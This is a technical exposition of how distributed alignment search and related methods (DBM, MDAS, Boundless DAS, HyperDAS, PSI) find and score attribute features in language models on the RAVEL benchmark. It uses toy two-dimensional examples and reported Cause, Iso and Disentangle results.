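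Texture has a different problem, because its only values are "hard" and "soft". When base and source differ, any disturbance that flips the answer produces the source's value. DBM's texture feature had an Iso of 97.7, almost the same as for size, but its Cause was 30.0, and some of that may come from accidental flips.

Later results on the same data show how much the baseline can vary. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses the scoring rules of MIB, in which half of the test pairs ask for the target attribute and half for another one. The resulting accuracy mixes effect and isolation in equal parts, much as the Disentangle score does. The paper includes a randomly chosen subspace, which has no training at all. These are its results on Gemma-2-2B, in percent, averaged over layers:

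| Intervention | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 |
| Random subspace | 61 | 50 | 55 |
| DBM | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 |

The random subspace scored higher than the whole-vector swap on all three attributes, as it did on Llama-3.1-8B. It also scored higher than DBM on language. DAS's 75% for the continent was 25 points above a chance level of 50%, but only 14 points above the random subspace. For the country, DAS scored seven points above the random subspace.

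The random subspace probably did better on continent than on language because more of the city pairs shared a continent. If intervening on the subspace changes almost nothing, the output is correct for pairs about other attributes and for target pairs in which the two cities share the value. An accuracy of 61% would then mean that about a fifth of the continent pairs shared a continent, and 55% that about a tenth of the language pairs shared a language. Those proportions are plausible for six continents and a dataset with many English- and Spanish-speaking cities.

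In an extreme case, leaving the network unchanged gets a perfect score. The same paper tests GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One variable in the high-level model is the identity of the repeated name. Changing that variable doesn't change the correct answer, so leaving the network unchanged has an interchange accuracy of 100%, slightly above the 98.8% that DAS reached in the paper's own run. The other variable, the position of the repeated name, does affect the answer. For that variable, leaving the network unchanged scored 33.3% and DAS scored 79.0%.

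### Pairs that share a value

Shared values also inflate Iso. Suppose a continent feature fully encodes the language, but 20% of the test pairs have the same language in both cities. The Iso share for language is then 0.2 when it should be 0.

The cleanest solution is to count only pairs that differ on the attribute in question. This also means choosing the pairs separately for each cell of the matrix, because two cities may share a language but not a time zone. If the data are already fixed, one can rescale. With a share s of pairs that have the same value, and assuming that the answer never changes on those pairs,

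corrected Iso share = (observed share − s)/(1 − s)

With s = 0.2, the correction reduces an observed share of 0.6 to 0.5. It matters most for attributes with few values and for attributes such as language, where a few values are very common.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* trained MDAS to find a language feature in Llama-3.1-8B, but the result had an interchange accuracy of only 14.3% on held-out data. Swaps worked in both directions for only about 10% of city pairs. About 98% of swaps worked among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed.

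The paper concludes that MDAS isolated the feature by collapsing it, so that it distinguished a few large language groups and lost most other information about language. The evidence also fits a feature that encodes nothing about language. Swapping such a feature between two Spanish-speaking cities would always work, because nothing is supposed to change, and swapping it from a Spanish-speaking city to a French-speaking one would always fail, so the graph would split into the same language groups. Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that the feature encodes anything about language, and most of those swaps failed.

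Even with these corrections, the choice of sources affects the scores. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and in MIB they fix in advance which source goes with each base. MIB therefore tests every method on the same pairs, with the same proportion of easy ones.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Iso covers only the attributes on RAVEL's list, which for cities has five besides the target. A perfect Iso score for the continent feature means that swapping it didn't change the model's answers about country, language, latitude, longitude or time zone. The feature could still carry other information. If the swap also changed the model's answers about the city's currency, population or climate, neither Iso nor any cell of the matrix would reflect it.

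This matters especially for methods that train on the list. MDAS is trained to keep certain answers unchanged, then tested on the same kinds of answer for new cities or new templates. Neither of RAVEL's test settings holds back an attribute. A researcher could, for example, leave the time zone out of training and check it only at the end, which would give some indication of how the feature affects attributes nobody thought to include.

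The number of attributes tested also affects the score. MIB's version of the city task has only continent, country and language, so it measures isolation on two other attributes instead of five. With five other attributes, complete entanglement with one of them lowers an otherwise perfect feature's Disentangle score by ten points. Adding 15 more attributes that the swap never affects would reduce that drop to 2.5 points.

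## Why training for the target effect alone leaves other attributes in the feature

To find a continent feature with DAS, a researcher supplies pairs of cities such as Paris and Tokyo and trains a subspace until replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo makes the model output "Asia" as Paris's continent. The training doesn't check whether the model still outputs "French" as the language spoken in Paris. A subspace that also encodes language can score equally well, and for some training pairs it scores better.

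### How DAS learns a subspace

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS to replace a brute-force search through groups of neurons. The researcher chooses a layer, a token and the number of directions, k, and gradient descent finds the directions.

1. Start with k orthonormal directions in activation space. They are the rows of the matrix W in the swap formula.
2. Take a base prompt about the continent, "Paris is in the continent of", and a source that mentions Tokyo. Swap the subspace from source to base and let the remaining layers run.
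3. Read off the probability p that the model gives to "Asia", the source's continent, and compute the cross-entropy, −log p. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.
4. Work out how the loss would change with each number in W, and adjust W to lower the loss while keeping its rows orthonormal. The model's own weights stay as they are.
5. Repeat with other pairs of cities.

If A is the target attribute, E the base city and E′ the source city, the loss is

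L(W) = average over pairs of −log P(A(E′)), on prompts about A, after swapping the subspace W

The original version of DAS learns a full rotation of the activation vector, which takes about 16.8 million numbers when the vector has 4,096 coordinates. Huang and colleagues learned only the k directions they needed. For 128 directions, that is about half a million numbers, and training on 1,000 pairs took about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

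Differential binary masking (DBM) gives each existing coordinate i a learned number mᵢ, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a weight between 0 and 1:

h_new,ᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T))·h_base,ᵢ + σ(mᵢ/T)·h_source,ᵢ

Early in training, a coordinate can be a blend of base and source. Lowering the temperature T pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so by the end the method either swaps a coordinate or leaves it alone. The loss is the same cross-entropy plus a penalty, λ·Σ|mᵢ|, that favours small masks.

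Plain DAS leaves the choice of k to the researcher. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well. It learns a full rotation together with boundaries that mark off a block of rotated coordinates for each high-level variable. For a block between boundaries b₁ and b₂, coordinate i has the weight

σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

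The mask is close to 1 inside the block and close to 0 outside it. A large β makes the edges gradual, so gradient descent can move them. Training then lowers β until the edges are sharp. Wu and colleagues' objective is again the cross-entropy against the expected answer.

### What these losses leave out

When the target is the continent, every prompt in these losses asks about the continent and every label names one, so a prompt about language, such as "People in Paris speak", never appears. Two subspaces that give the correct continent the same probability on every training pair have the same cross-entropy, even if one of them also changes "French" to "Japanese". DBM's penalty depends only on the number of coordinates swapped, regardless of what they encode. In the network that stores A + B and A − B as separate coordinates, training on pairs in which A and B change together would lead DBM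 to swap only the sum, because that coordinate is enough to change A, even though it also changes B.

This gap comes from the training prompts, because DAS takes its labels from a high-level model whose output may depend on several variables. Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, which had to say "yes" only if a price lay within a given range. Their high-level model checks the lower and upper bounds separately. In one example, the base price is $1.50 and the range is $2.50 to $7.50, so the lower check fails. The source price is $9.50 and the range is $3.50 to $8.50, so the lower check succeeds and the upper one fails. The correct answer to both prompts is "no".

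Moving only the lower check from source to base should produce "yes", since the base price already passes the upper check. A subspace that also moves the upper check would produce "no", so in this case the cross-entropy loss does penalise a feature for carrying something extra. This may help explain why successful runs ended with narrow features that used 5–10% of the space per variable. Interchange accuracy for the lower check reached 90%.

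A question about a city's continent has no second variable of this kind. If the swap moves everything about Tokyo into Paris, the answer is "Asia", which matches the label.

### Surplus directions cost nothing

Suppose a few directions are enough to set the continent. Adding another direction that does not affect the continent answer leaves the loss unchanged, whatever that direction does to the language. One can keep adding directions until the subspace is the whole activation space.

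The swap then replaces Paris's vector with Tokyo's. If the later layers get all their information about the city from this vector, the model gives "Asia" the same probability as it would for a prompt about Tokyo. For a fact the model has learned well, that probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero, so no smaller subspace can do noticeably better. The same holds for country, language and time zone, so the whole space can be optimal for every attribute at once.

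Plain DAS fixes k in advance, so it must fill all k directions even if the target attribute needs fewer. If the continent needs ten directions and k is 512, the loss barely constrains the other 502. Suppose they stay where they were randomly initialized. For a quantity that the model reads linearly from an n-dimensional vector, swapping a random k-dimensional subspace moves the quantity, on average, k/n of the way from the base's value to the source's. With n = 4,096, that is less than 1% of the way for 32 directions, an eighth for 512, and half for 2,048. We would expect answers to start changing at roughly halfway. Trained directions are not random, so these fractions only indicate what to expect from the unused part of a large feature.

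Learning the feature's size doesn't reliably keep other attributes out. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in column arithmetic in two versions of a language model. The learned features had 2,137 and 2,102 of the 4,096 dimensions, just over half of the space. On held-out problems, swapping them gave the expected answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. In the version with the 1.6% rate, the feature was still large enough that swapping it changed at least one digit that should have stayed the same in 37.5% of cases.

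### When two attributes change together

The other failure can happen with a single direction. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, h = (a, b). The model answers questions about attribute A from the sign of a + 0.5b, and questions about attribute B from the sign of b. Let the base be (1, 1) and the source (−1, −1), so that they differ in both attributes, as Paris and Tokyo do. The A readout, a + 0.5b, is 1.5 for the base and −1.5 for the source.

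Swapping only the first coordinate gives (−1, 1). The A readout is now −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the answer about A changes to the source's. The answer about B stays the same because b is still 1. The first coordinate is therefore a clean feature for A by both standards.

Suppose we instead swap along the diagonal, the direction at 45° to the first axis. The difference between source and base, (−2, −2), lies entirely along this direction, so the swap transfers all of it and gives (−1, −1). The A readout is now −1.5, and the answer about B has changed too.

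For a direction at angle θ to the first axis, the A readout after the swap is

1.5 − 2·(cos θ + 0.5 sin θ)·(cos θ + sin θ)

The first bracket measures how strongly a move in this direction affects the A readout, and the second measures how much of the difference between base and source lies along it. The first is largest at about 27° and the second at 45°, so their product is largest halfway between, at about 36°. There the product is 1.54 and the A readout is −1.58. The vector is then (−1.26, −0.63), so the answer about B has flipped.

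If the A readout is the log odds of the base's value over the source's, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the readout after the swap. This loss falls whenever z becomes more negative, even if the answer has already changed. The clean direction has a loss of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the diagonal and 0.19 for the direction at 36°. Even if training started at the clean direction, the first step would tilt it towards b.

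All three directions produce the source's answer about A, so they would all have a Cause score of 100%. But their losses differ, and the clean direction has the highest loss.

### An effect larger than the whole vector's

Swapping only the direction at 36° gives a readout of −1.58, slightly beyond the −1.5 that results from swapping the whole vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if one splits a vector into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the direction at 36° changes the A readout by −3.08, and the direction at right angles to it changes the readout by +0.08, for a total of −3.

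Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same excess in Llama-3.2-3B on RAVEL prompts about the language of a city. They intervened on the last activation vector before the output, where swapping the whole vector has exactly the effect of changing the whole input. The direction that DAS learned with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole vector on all 100 test pairs. When they replaced the cross-entropy with a squared error whose target was the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared. They attribute the excess largely to the objective, so a larger effect need not mean that DAS isolated the language better.

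Their change of objective corrects the size of the effect on A but does not ensure that the feature isolates A. In the two-dimensional example, swapping along either of two directions, at about 27° and 45°, has exactly the same effect on A as swapping the whole vector. Swapping along the first moves b from 1 to −0.2, and swapping along the second moves it to −1, so both also change the answer about B.

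A learned direction may also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, but this concerns what the model computes, not how many attributes the feature carries.

### What independent pairs can fix

The diagonal did well because A and B always changed together. Suppose we choose pairs that still differ in A, but set b to 1 or −1 at random, independently for base and source. One such pair has the base (1, −1) and the source (−1, 1). Their difference, (−2, 2), is at right angles to the diagonal, so swapping the component along the diagonal changes nothing and the answer about A stays wrong.

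The table gives the results for the original pair and the average loss over independent pairs.

| What the swap transfers | A readout, original pair | b, original pair | Loss, original pair | Loss, independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Direction at 13° | −1.12 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Direction at 36° | −1.58 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Diagonal, 45° | −1.50 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
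| Whole vector | −1.50 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

With independent pairs, the best single direction is at about 13°. It still leans slightly towards b because b has some weight in the model's answers about A. Swapping the feature shifts b, but never enough to change its sign, so the answer about B stays the same on every pair. The feature is therefore not entangled by the behavioural definition.

Swapping the whole vector, however, has the same average loss as swapping the first axis alone. The A readout contains the base's b after the first-axis swap and the source's b after the whole-vector swap, and both are equally likely to be 1 or −1. But the first-axis swap always preserves B, while the whole-vector swap always replaces it with the source's value. With independent pairs, a direction no longer lowers the loss by carrying B, but transferring B in a separate direction doesn't raise the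 loss either. A researcher who sets k to 2 in this example will get the whole plane whatever the training pairs are.

A city's country and continent cannot be fully independent, because two cities in the same country are nearly always on the same continent. Including more pairs such as Paris and Rome, which share a continent but not a country, would weaken the correlation without removing it.

Attributes can also be correlated in the training pairs by design. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Boundless DAS to study how models choose a pronoun for someone such as "the technician". The model might reuse the pronoun the text gave this person, follow the stereotype for the occupation, or repeat the most recent pronoun. In one of the training sets, the source text calls the technician "he", which also matches the stereotype. The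 first two mechanisms then give the same label, so the loss on those pairs can't be used to distinguish them.

The subspaces trained for these two mechanisms did behave similarly. On the three test sets in OLMo-2-13B, one scored 54%, 56% and 80%, and the other 54%, 61% and 82%. The subspace for the most recent pronoun had a different pattern. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two subspaces overlap, and their analysis of attention heads suggests that the model uses a shared route for both. The pairs may have contributed to the overlap, but are unlikely to fully explain it, because the text's pronoun and the stereotype differ in the sources of the other two training sets.

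### DAS on RAVEL's cities

In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran experiments on Llama2-7B that show what happens when DAS is trained on the target effect alone. For cities, they intervened at layer 16 on the last token of the city's name. These are the scores on unseen cities, in percent, for DAS and DBM.

| Attribute | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | DBM Cause | DBM Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
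| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 54.3 | 42.9 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 59.8 | 45.1 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 44.9 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 54.0 | 72.2 |
| Average | 73.0 | 51.3 | 61.0 | 52.6 |

Swapping DAS's country feature gave the source city's country 83.8% of the time, one of DAS's best Cause scores, but left only 30.1% of the answers about other attributes intact (its Iso score). On familiar cities in new prompt templates, Cause rose to 89.3% and Iso fell to 17.7%, so the swap was close to replacing one city with another.

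Some of this damage may be correct, since a city that moves to Japan should also move to Asia. But that can't explain an Iso as low as 17.7, which is an average over five attributes. Even if every continent and time zone answer had correctly changed, the average for language, latitude and longitude would still be only about 30%.

DBM's features are subsets of the vector's own coordinates, so it has fewer ways than DAS to produce the target effect. This restriction did little to keep other attributes out, since DBM's average Iso score was only 1.3 points higher than DAS's. Its Cause score was lower on nearly every attribute.

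In Huang and colleagues' matrix for DAS, swapping nearly every feature changed the answers about continent and time zone. For example, features trained for latitude or language also changed the continent. The continent and time zone features affected other attributes less, and had the two highest Iso scores. One reason for this asymmetry may be that there are only six continents, so a swap that transfers a city's rough location can change the answer, while naming the right country or longitude takes more detail.

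Test cities that shared a continent can't be the main reason for this pattern, because they would also have raised the off-diagonal values in the MDAS matrix, which were all low. The MDAS result also makes it unlikely that how the model stores attributes forced DAS to move the continent along with everything else. Much of the entanglement in the DAS features seems to come from their training objective.

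### The size of the feature

Larger features tend to have a higher Cause and a lower Iso, as one would expect if the extra directions help complete the target effect but also carry more information about the source city.

Huang and colleagues chose k by the Disentangle score, half of which is Iso, so the DAS scores above already include some protection against oversized features. They still chose 512 or 2,048 directions for most attributes. A researcher with no prompts about other attributes would have to choose k by the target effect, which tends to favour even larger features. The first DAS experiments, which had no such prompts, show this pattern. In the network that compares pairs of objects, with 16 neurons per layer, interchange accuracy for the two equalities rose from 88% to 97% to 100% as Geiger and colleagues increased the intervention size from 1 to 2 to 8. Larger interventions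 were less risky there because the answer depended on both equalities, so mixing them up would have produced errors.

Choosing k = 1 rules out surplus directions. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* to study grammar in four models and fifteen languages. They trained each direction with cross-entropy on pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", where the verb should change from "is" to "are". The sentences differ only in number, so gender, for example, can't vary along with it. In the two-dimensional example, the best direction for pairs with the same b in base and source is again about 13°, where the swap preserves B.

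The loss still contains no prompts about gender, so Boguraev and colleagues checked for side effects after training. They applied each direction to the other grammatical constructions and to the original sentences with unrelated words as the possible continuations. The directions had significantly larger effects on the same construction in other languages than on these controls. Matched pairs that differ only in the target attribute are easy to write for grammar, but nobody can find two cities that differ in country and agree on language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

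## Training for effect and isolation together

When researchers train a continent feature, they can include prompts about Paris's language, country and time zone, each labeled with the correct answer for Paris. If the feature also carries Tokyo's language, it produces errors during training that gradient descent can reduce. Huang and colleagues built multi-task DAS (MDAS) on this idea.

### The MDAS loss

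MDAS keeps the DAS loss as its Cause term, L_Cause, and adds an isolation term for each other attribute B. As before, F_A is the feature for attribute A and E is the base entity:

L_Iso(B) = average of −log P(B(E)), on prompts about B, after swapping F_A

L = L_Cause + (1/m) · Σ L_Iso(B)

Here m is the number of other attributes. For cities m is five, so each isolation term has a fifth of the Cause term's weight, and the five together have the same weight as the Cause term.

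Replacing Paris's whole vector with Tokyo's makes L_Cause almost zero, but if the model then gives "French" a probability of 1%, that prompt adds 4.6 to the language term. Intervening on an empty feature produces almost no isolation loss, but if "Asia" is left with a probability of 1%, L_Cause is 4.6. Both interventions get a Disentangle score of around 50% and do badly on this loss.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the effect on learned directions. The model answers questions about A from the sign of a + 0.5b and questions about B from the sign of b. The base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, −1). If b is the log odds of the base's value for B, the isolation loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵇ), with b measured after the swap.

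| What the swap transfers | Cause loss | Isolation loss | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Direction at 7° | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Direction at 36° | 0.19 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Whole vector | 0.20 | 1.31 | 1.51 |

The best single direction is at 36° with the Cause loss alone and at about 7° with both losses. The direction at 7° still leans a little towards b, because b helps to change the answer about A, but the swap only lowers b from 1 to 0.73, so the answer about B stays the same.

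The isolation term also penalizes surplus directions. When b varied independently in base and source, swapping the first axis and swapping the whole plane had the same average Cause loss, 0.34. The isolation loss is 0.31 for the first axis and 0.81 for the plane, so training on both losses favors leaving the second direction out.

MDAS still does not penalize a surplus direction that affects none of the listed attributes. Like DAS, it must choose k directions even if the target attribute needs fewer. The rest can be directions that can be swapped with little increase in the loss, such as those along which cities hardly differ.

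### The same loss for masks

Multi-task DBM (MDBM) uses the same terms to learn which existing coordinates to swap. Huang and colleagues found that it generally worked better without DBM's penalty on mask size. They suggest that the isolation terms already favour small masks, since most extra coordinates would disturb some other attribute.

A mask can drop coordinates but can't rotate them. In the earlier network that stores A + B and A − B, no mask can change A alone when base and source differ in both attributes, however heavily the loss penalises changes to B. MDAS can rotate these coordinates by 45° and swap only A's coordinate.

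### Results on Llama2-7B

These are the 2024 results, in percent. The Cause and Iso columns are averages of Huang and colleagues' scores for the five entity types.

| Test setting | Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen entities | DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| | MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| | DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| | MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 |
| Unseen templates | DBM | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
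| | MDBM | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| | DAS | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| | MDAS | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

MDAS had the highest Disentangle score in both settings. On unseen entities, its gain of 3.6 points combined a rise of almost 23 points in Iso with a fall of about 15 in Cause. After that fall in Cause, only a third of the swaps produced the source's value.

MDBM's small gain on unseen entities came entirely from Cause. For Nobel laureates, Cause rose from 32.5 with DBM to 39.9 with MDBM, but Iso fell from 83.2 to 64.7 even though MDBM adds isolation terms. This is probably because the size penalty kept DBM's masks so small that they changed little, while MDBM was mostly trained without that penalty. Each score comes from a single run, so a difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence that MDBM is better.

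The gain also varied by entity type. On unseen templates, MDAS improved on DAS by 22.7 points for Nobel laureates and 12.6 for cities. The improvement was less than five points for occupations and two for physical objects, and there was none for verbs.

### The price in Cause

For unseen cities, Iso rose from 51.3 with DAS to 89.8 with MDAS, while Cause fell from 73.0 to 57.1. Every attribute followed this pattern. The table gives MDAS's scores, with the change from DAS in brackets.

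| Attribute | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.2 (−17.2) | 92.1 (+24.8) |
| Country | 65.6 (−18.2) | 82.7 (+52.6) |
| Language | 51.7 (−22.3) | 86.4 (+50.1) |
| Latitude | 47.6 (−15.6) | 91.4 (+38.7) |
| Longitude | 46.0 (−10.6) | 93.1 (+42.8) |
| Time zone | 62.4 (−11.6) | 92.9 (+21.9) |

The two-dimensional example suggests why Cause falls. Swapping the direction at 7° moves the A readout only to −0.85, compared with −1.58 for the one at 36°. Both change the answer here, but the smaller change leaves less margin and may not be enough on harder pairs. Some of DAS's successes may have depended on moving so much of Tokyo's representation into Paris's that the model treated the city as Tokyo. Losing those successes would be little evidence against the MDAS feature. Others may have depended on directions that the model uses for the target attribute, and Cause alone doesn't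 distinguish the two cases.

Cause doesn't always fall this much. For Nobel laureates in new templates, MDAS raised Iso from 42.4 to 86.9, and Cause went from 50.7 to 51.5. For the country-of-birth feature, Iso rose from 37.1 to 86.6, while Cause was 72.8 under both DAS and MDAS. The DAS feature had evidently included a lot that wasn't necessary for the target effect. At the other extreme, for the language of a city in new templates, Iso rose from 27.7 to 90.3, but Cause fell from 54.0 to 20.0.

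How much Cause one gives up for Iso depends partly on the weights in the loss. If we multiply the isolation term in the two-dimensional example by six, the best single direction lies about 10° on the other side of the first axis. The A readout after the swap is then slightly above zero, so the answer about A no longer changes. Equal weights match the Disentangle score, which counts effect and isolation equally, but nothing about the model requires them. Someone editing a deployed model might accept a weaker effect to get fewer side effects.

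MDAS's results also depend on the layer. Huang and colleagues tested its country feature across the layers of Llama2-7B and found that in the early layers it failed to generalise to unseen cities. From layer 8 the feature's Cause score was fairly high, but its Iso score was only about 0.5 and didn't reach 0.8 until layer 16. The loss function was the same at every layer, so the model seems to separate country from the other attributes gradually.

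Huang and colleagues give two different accounts of how large these features are. In the main text, they report that MDAS reached high Disentangle scores with features of 4% of the dimensions, which would be about 164 of 4,096. In the appendix, they report that for most attributes the larger sizes they tried, such as 512 (12.5%) or 2,048 (50%), gave higher scores. The appendix covers DAS and MDAS together, which may explain part of the difference, but 4% isn't one of the four sizes listed there. The closest is 128 dimensions, or about 3%. Citing MDAS as evidence that attributes occupy small subspaces therefore isn't safe.

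### HyperDAS: a network that chooses where to intervene

MDAS needs a researcher to choose the token, and it learns a separate subspace for each attribute. HyperDAS trains a second network, a *hypernetwork*, to choose the tokens and build the subspace. *HyperDAS* describes the procedure for one layer of Llama3-8B:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description such as "the country of a city". It can also read the activations of Llama3-8B on the base and source prompts. It condenses all this into one vector.
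2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving a base token alone. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it might pair "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It computes a second vector, v, and uses it to adjust a shared matrix R′, whose rows are 128 orthonormal directions.
4. It swaps the resulting subspace between the paired tokens.

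The adjustment in the third step is a *Householder reflection*:

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

R = R′H

H reflects the activation space across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of R stay orthonormal. The hypernetwork has to produce only one vector instead of 128.

This saving restricts how far the subspaces can differ. A reflection leaves every vector in its hyperplane unchanged, and that hyperplane contains at least 127 of the shared subspace's 128 dimensions, so at most one dimension can move. Two subspaces that the same trained hypernetwork builds, say for country and latitude, therefore have at least 126 dimensions in common. If swapping one changes the country and swapping the other doesn't, the difference must come from the remaining dimensions or the choice of tokens. Choosing tokens was not enough by itself. When the researchers let the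 hypernetwork choose tokens but swapped the whole vector at those tokens, Cause for cities fell to 0.8 and Iso was 97.4, so the hypernetwork had learned to do almost nothing.

The vector v can also vary between pairs of prompts, because the hypernetwork takes both prompts as input. HyperDAS may therefore use slightly different subspaces for the same attribute, whereas MDAS uses a single subspace for each attribute.

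### Two ways to score well without isolating anything

Suppose the description specifies latitude and the base prompt is "Vienna is a city in the country of". The correct answer after the swap is still "Austria". A hypernetwork that can read the whole prompt can detect that it concerns country, not latitude, and skip the intervention. When the description and prompt match, it can swap anything that has the right effect, including the entire city. It would then score well on both Cause and Iso with a completely entangled feature.

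The researchers found that HyperDAS learned this shortcut. They blocked it by hiding the base prompt's activations, starting at the mention of the attribute, so the hypernetwork could neither read nor intervene on them. The activations at "Vienna" can't contain information about the question, because the question comes later in the text.

This protection is less certain for prompts that begin with a worked example. In "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", the word "country" comes before "Tokyo", so the activations at "Tokyo" may already reflect the question. In one of the paper's ablations, removing the attention modules that read Llama3-8B's activations lowered the hypernetwork's Cause for cities only from 70.8 to 68.2, but lowered its Iso from 93.9 to 83.9. We would expect this if the full hypernetwork had inferred some of the questions from the prompts. It might also have used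 the activations for something legitimate, such as adapting the subspace to the city.

HyperDAS could exploit a different weakness through its choice of tokens. Gradient descent can't train an all-or-nothing choice, so the hypernetwork blends activations from several tokens during training. At test time, each base token can be paired with at most one source token, and each source token with at most one base token. A *sparsity loss* prepares the hypernetwork for this restriction by penalising any source token whose weights over the base tokens add up to more than 1. The loss's own weight starts at zero and rises to 1.5 over the second half of training.

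Three runs on occupations, each with a different amount of sparsity loss, all had a Disentangle score of about 94% when blending was allowed. With no sparsity loss, the hypernetwork copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt, and the result failed under one-to-one pairing. With too much, it blended all the source activations together, which is closer to writing a new activation than to swapping an existing feature, and it failed completely under one-to-one pairing. The 94% score is therefore weak evidence about a feature unless the test also forbids blending.

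### How HyperDAS compares with MDAS

The results below are percentages for Llama3-8B. The *symmetric* version of HyperDAS treats base and source alike when choosing tokens, on the reasoning that if a concept has a location, a researcher should read it and overwrite it in the same place.

| Method | City Cause | City Iso | Disentangle, all entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
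| HyperDAS, asymmetric | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric, one network for all types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network for all types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

For cities, HyperDAS improved on MDAS in both Cause and Iso, so part of MDAS's shortfall comes from the method, not the model. For Nobel laureates, the two scored almost the same, with a Cause of 55.4 against 56.0 and an Iso of 95.1 against 93.5.

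The symmetric version did slightly better than the asymmetric one on cities. Its average was lower mostly because of verbs, where its Cause was 42.3 and the asymmetric version's was 93.0. When the researchers trained a single symmetric network on all five types, its Cause was between 2.0 and 21.6 and its Iso was above 94 on every type. That network's score of 54.8 is barely better than an empty feature's.

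The asymmetric network is the best version but also the hardest to interpret. On three-token entities, it nearly always read the attribute from the last token of the source entity but favoured the second-to-last token of the base entity for writing it. A successful swap between different positions does not necessarily show that the model itself stores the attribute at either one.

We can't compare these scores directly with the 2024 ones because the model is different, and the dataset has only two of the four verb attributes and leaves out the gender bias of occupations. Every entity in the test also appears in the training data, and only the prompts are new, so the closest 2024 setting is the one with unseen templates. The score of 84.7 therefore doesn't measure how well HyperDAS works on entities that weren't in its training data.

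An epoch of training on the country attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation for HyperDAS as for MDAS. But HyperDAS needs less memory than MDAS when there are many attributes, because it uses one network for all of them. The researchers estimate that HyperDAS needs 68 GB for all 23 of RAVEL's attributes, while training 23 MDAS features together needs 110 GB.

### Isolation targets from the model itself

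To train a feature to leave the language alone, one needs to know what the model says about the language without a swap. The model can supply this. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI) does so with a learned subspace and a list of possible answers. For the city task, the list contains the names of countries, continents and languages, each cut to its first token. Let q be the model's probabilities over this list, rescaled to add up to 1. The target after a swap is

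τ = γ·q(source) + (1 − γ)·q(base)

where γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the target attribute and 0 if it asks about another. A researcher has to supply that one bit for each prompt, but not the correct answer. The source text may not ask about any attribute, so PSI runs one extra prompt to find the model's answer for the source city.

PSI's isolation target is stricter than MDAS's in one respect. MDAS raises the probability of the base's correct value, while PSI aims to keep the whole distribution over the list unchanged, including any uncertainty between two answers.

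On Mueller and colleagues' version of the city task, however, PSI did worse than DAS for all three attributes in both models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, PSI's accuracy averaged over layers was 64% for continent, 54% for country and 60% for language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS and 62%, 51% and 56% for a random subspace. This version of DAS can also learn isolation, because when a training pair asks about another attribute, the high-level model labels it with the base input's value.

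The paper attributes PSI's lower scores to the targets. The model's probabilities over the list were often spread out, and on prompts about the continent the correct value ranked first only 43.8% of the time. PSI still used correct answers to filter out facts that the model got wrong. On this task, then, PSI reduced the work needed to specify isolation without making it easier to achieve.

### What these objectives leave unprotected

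Every attribute that a feature should not affect needs its own prompts, and MDAS also needs the correct answers. For cities, HyperDAS trained on 8,250 isolation examples for each of the six target attributes. Collecting this data is manageable for facts in a public database, but much harder for an attribute such as tone or honesty, where the answer is rarely a single word.

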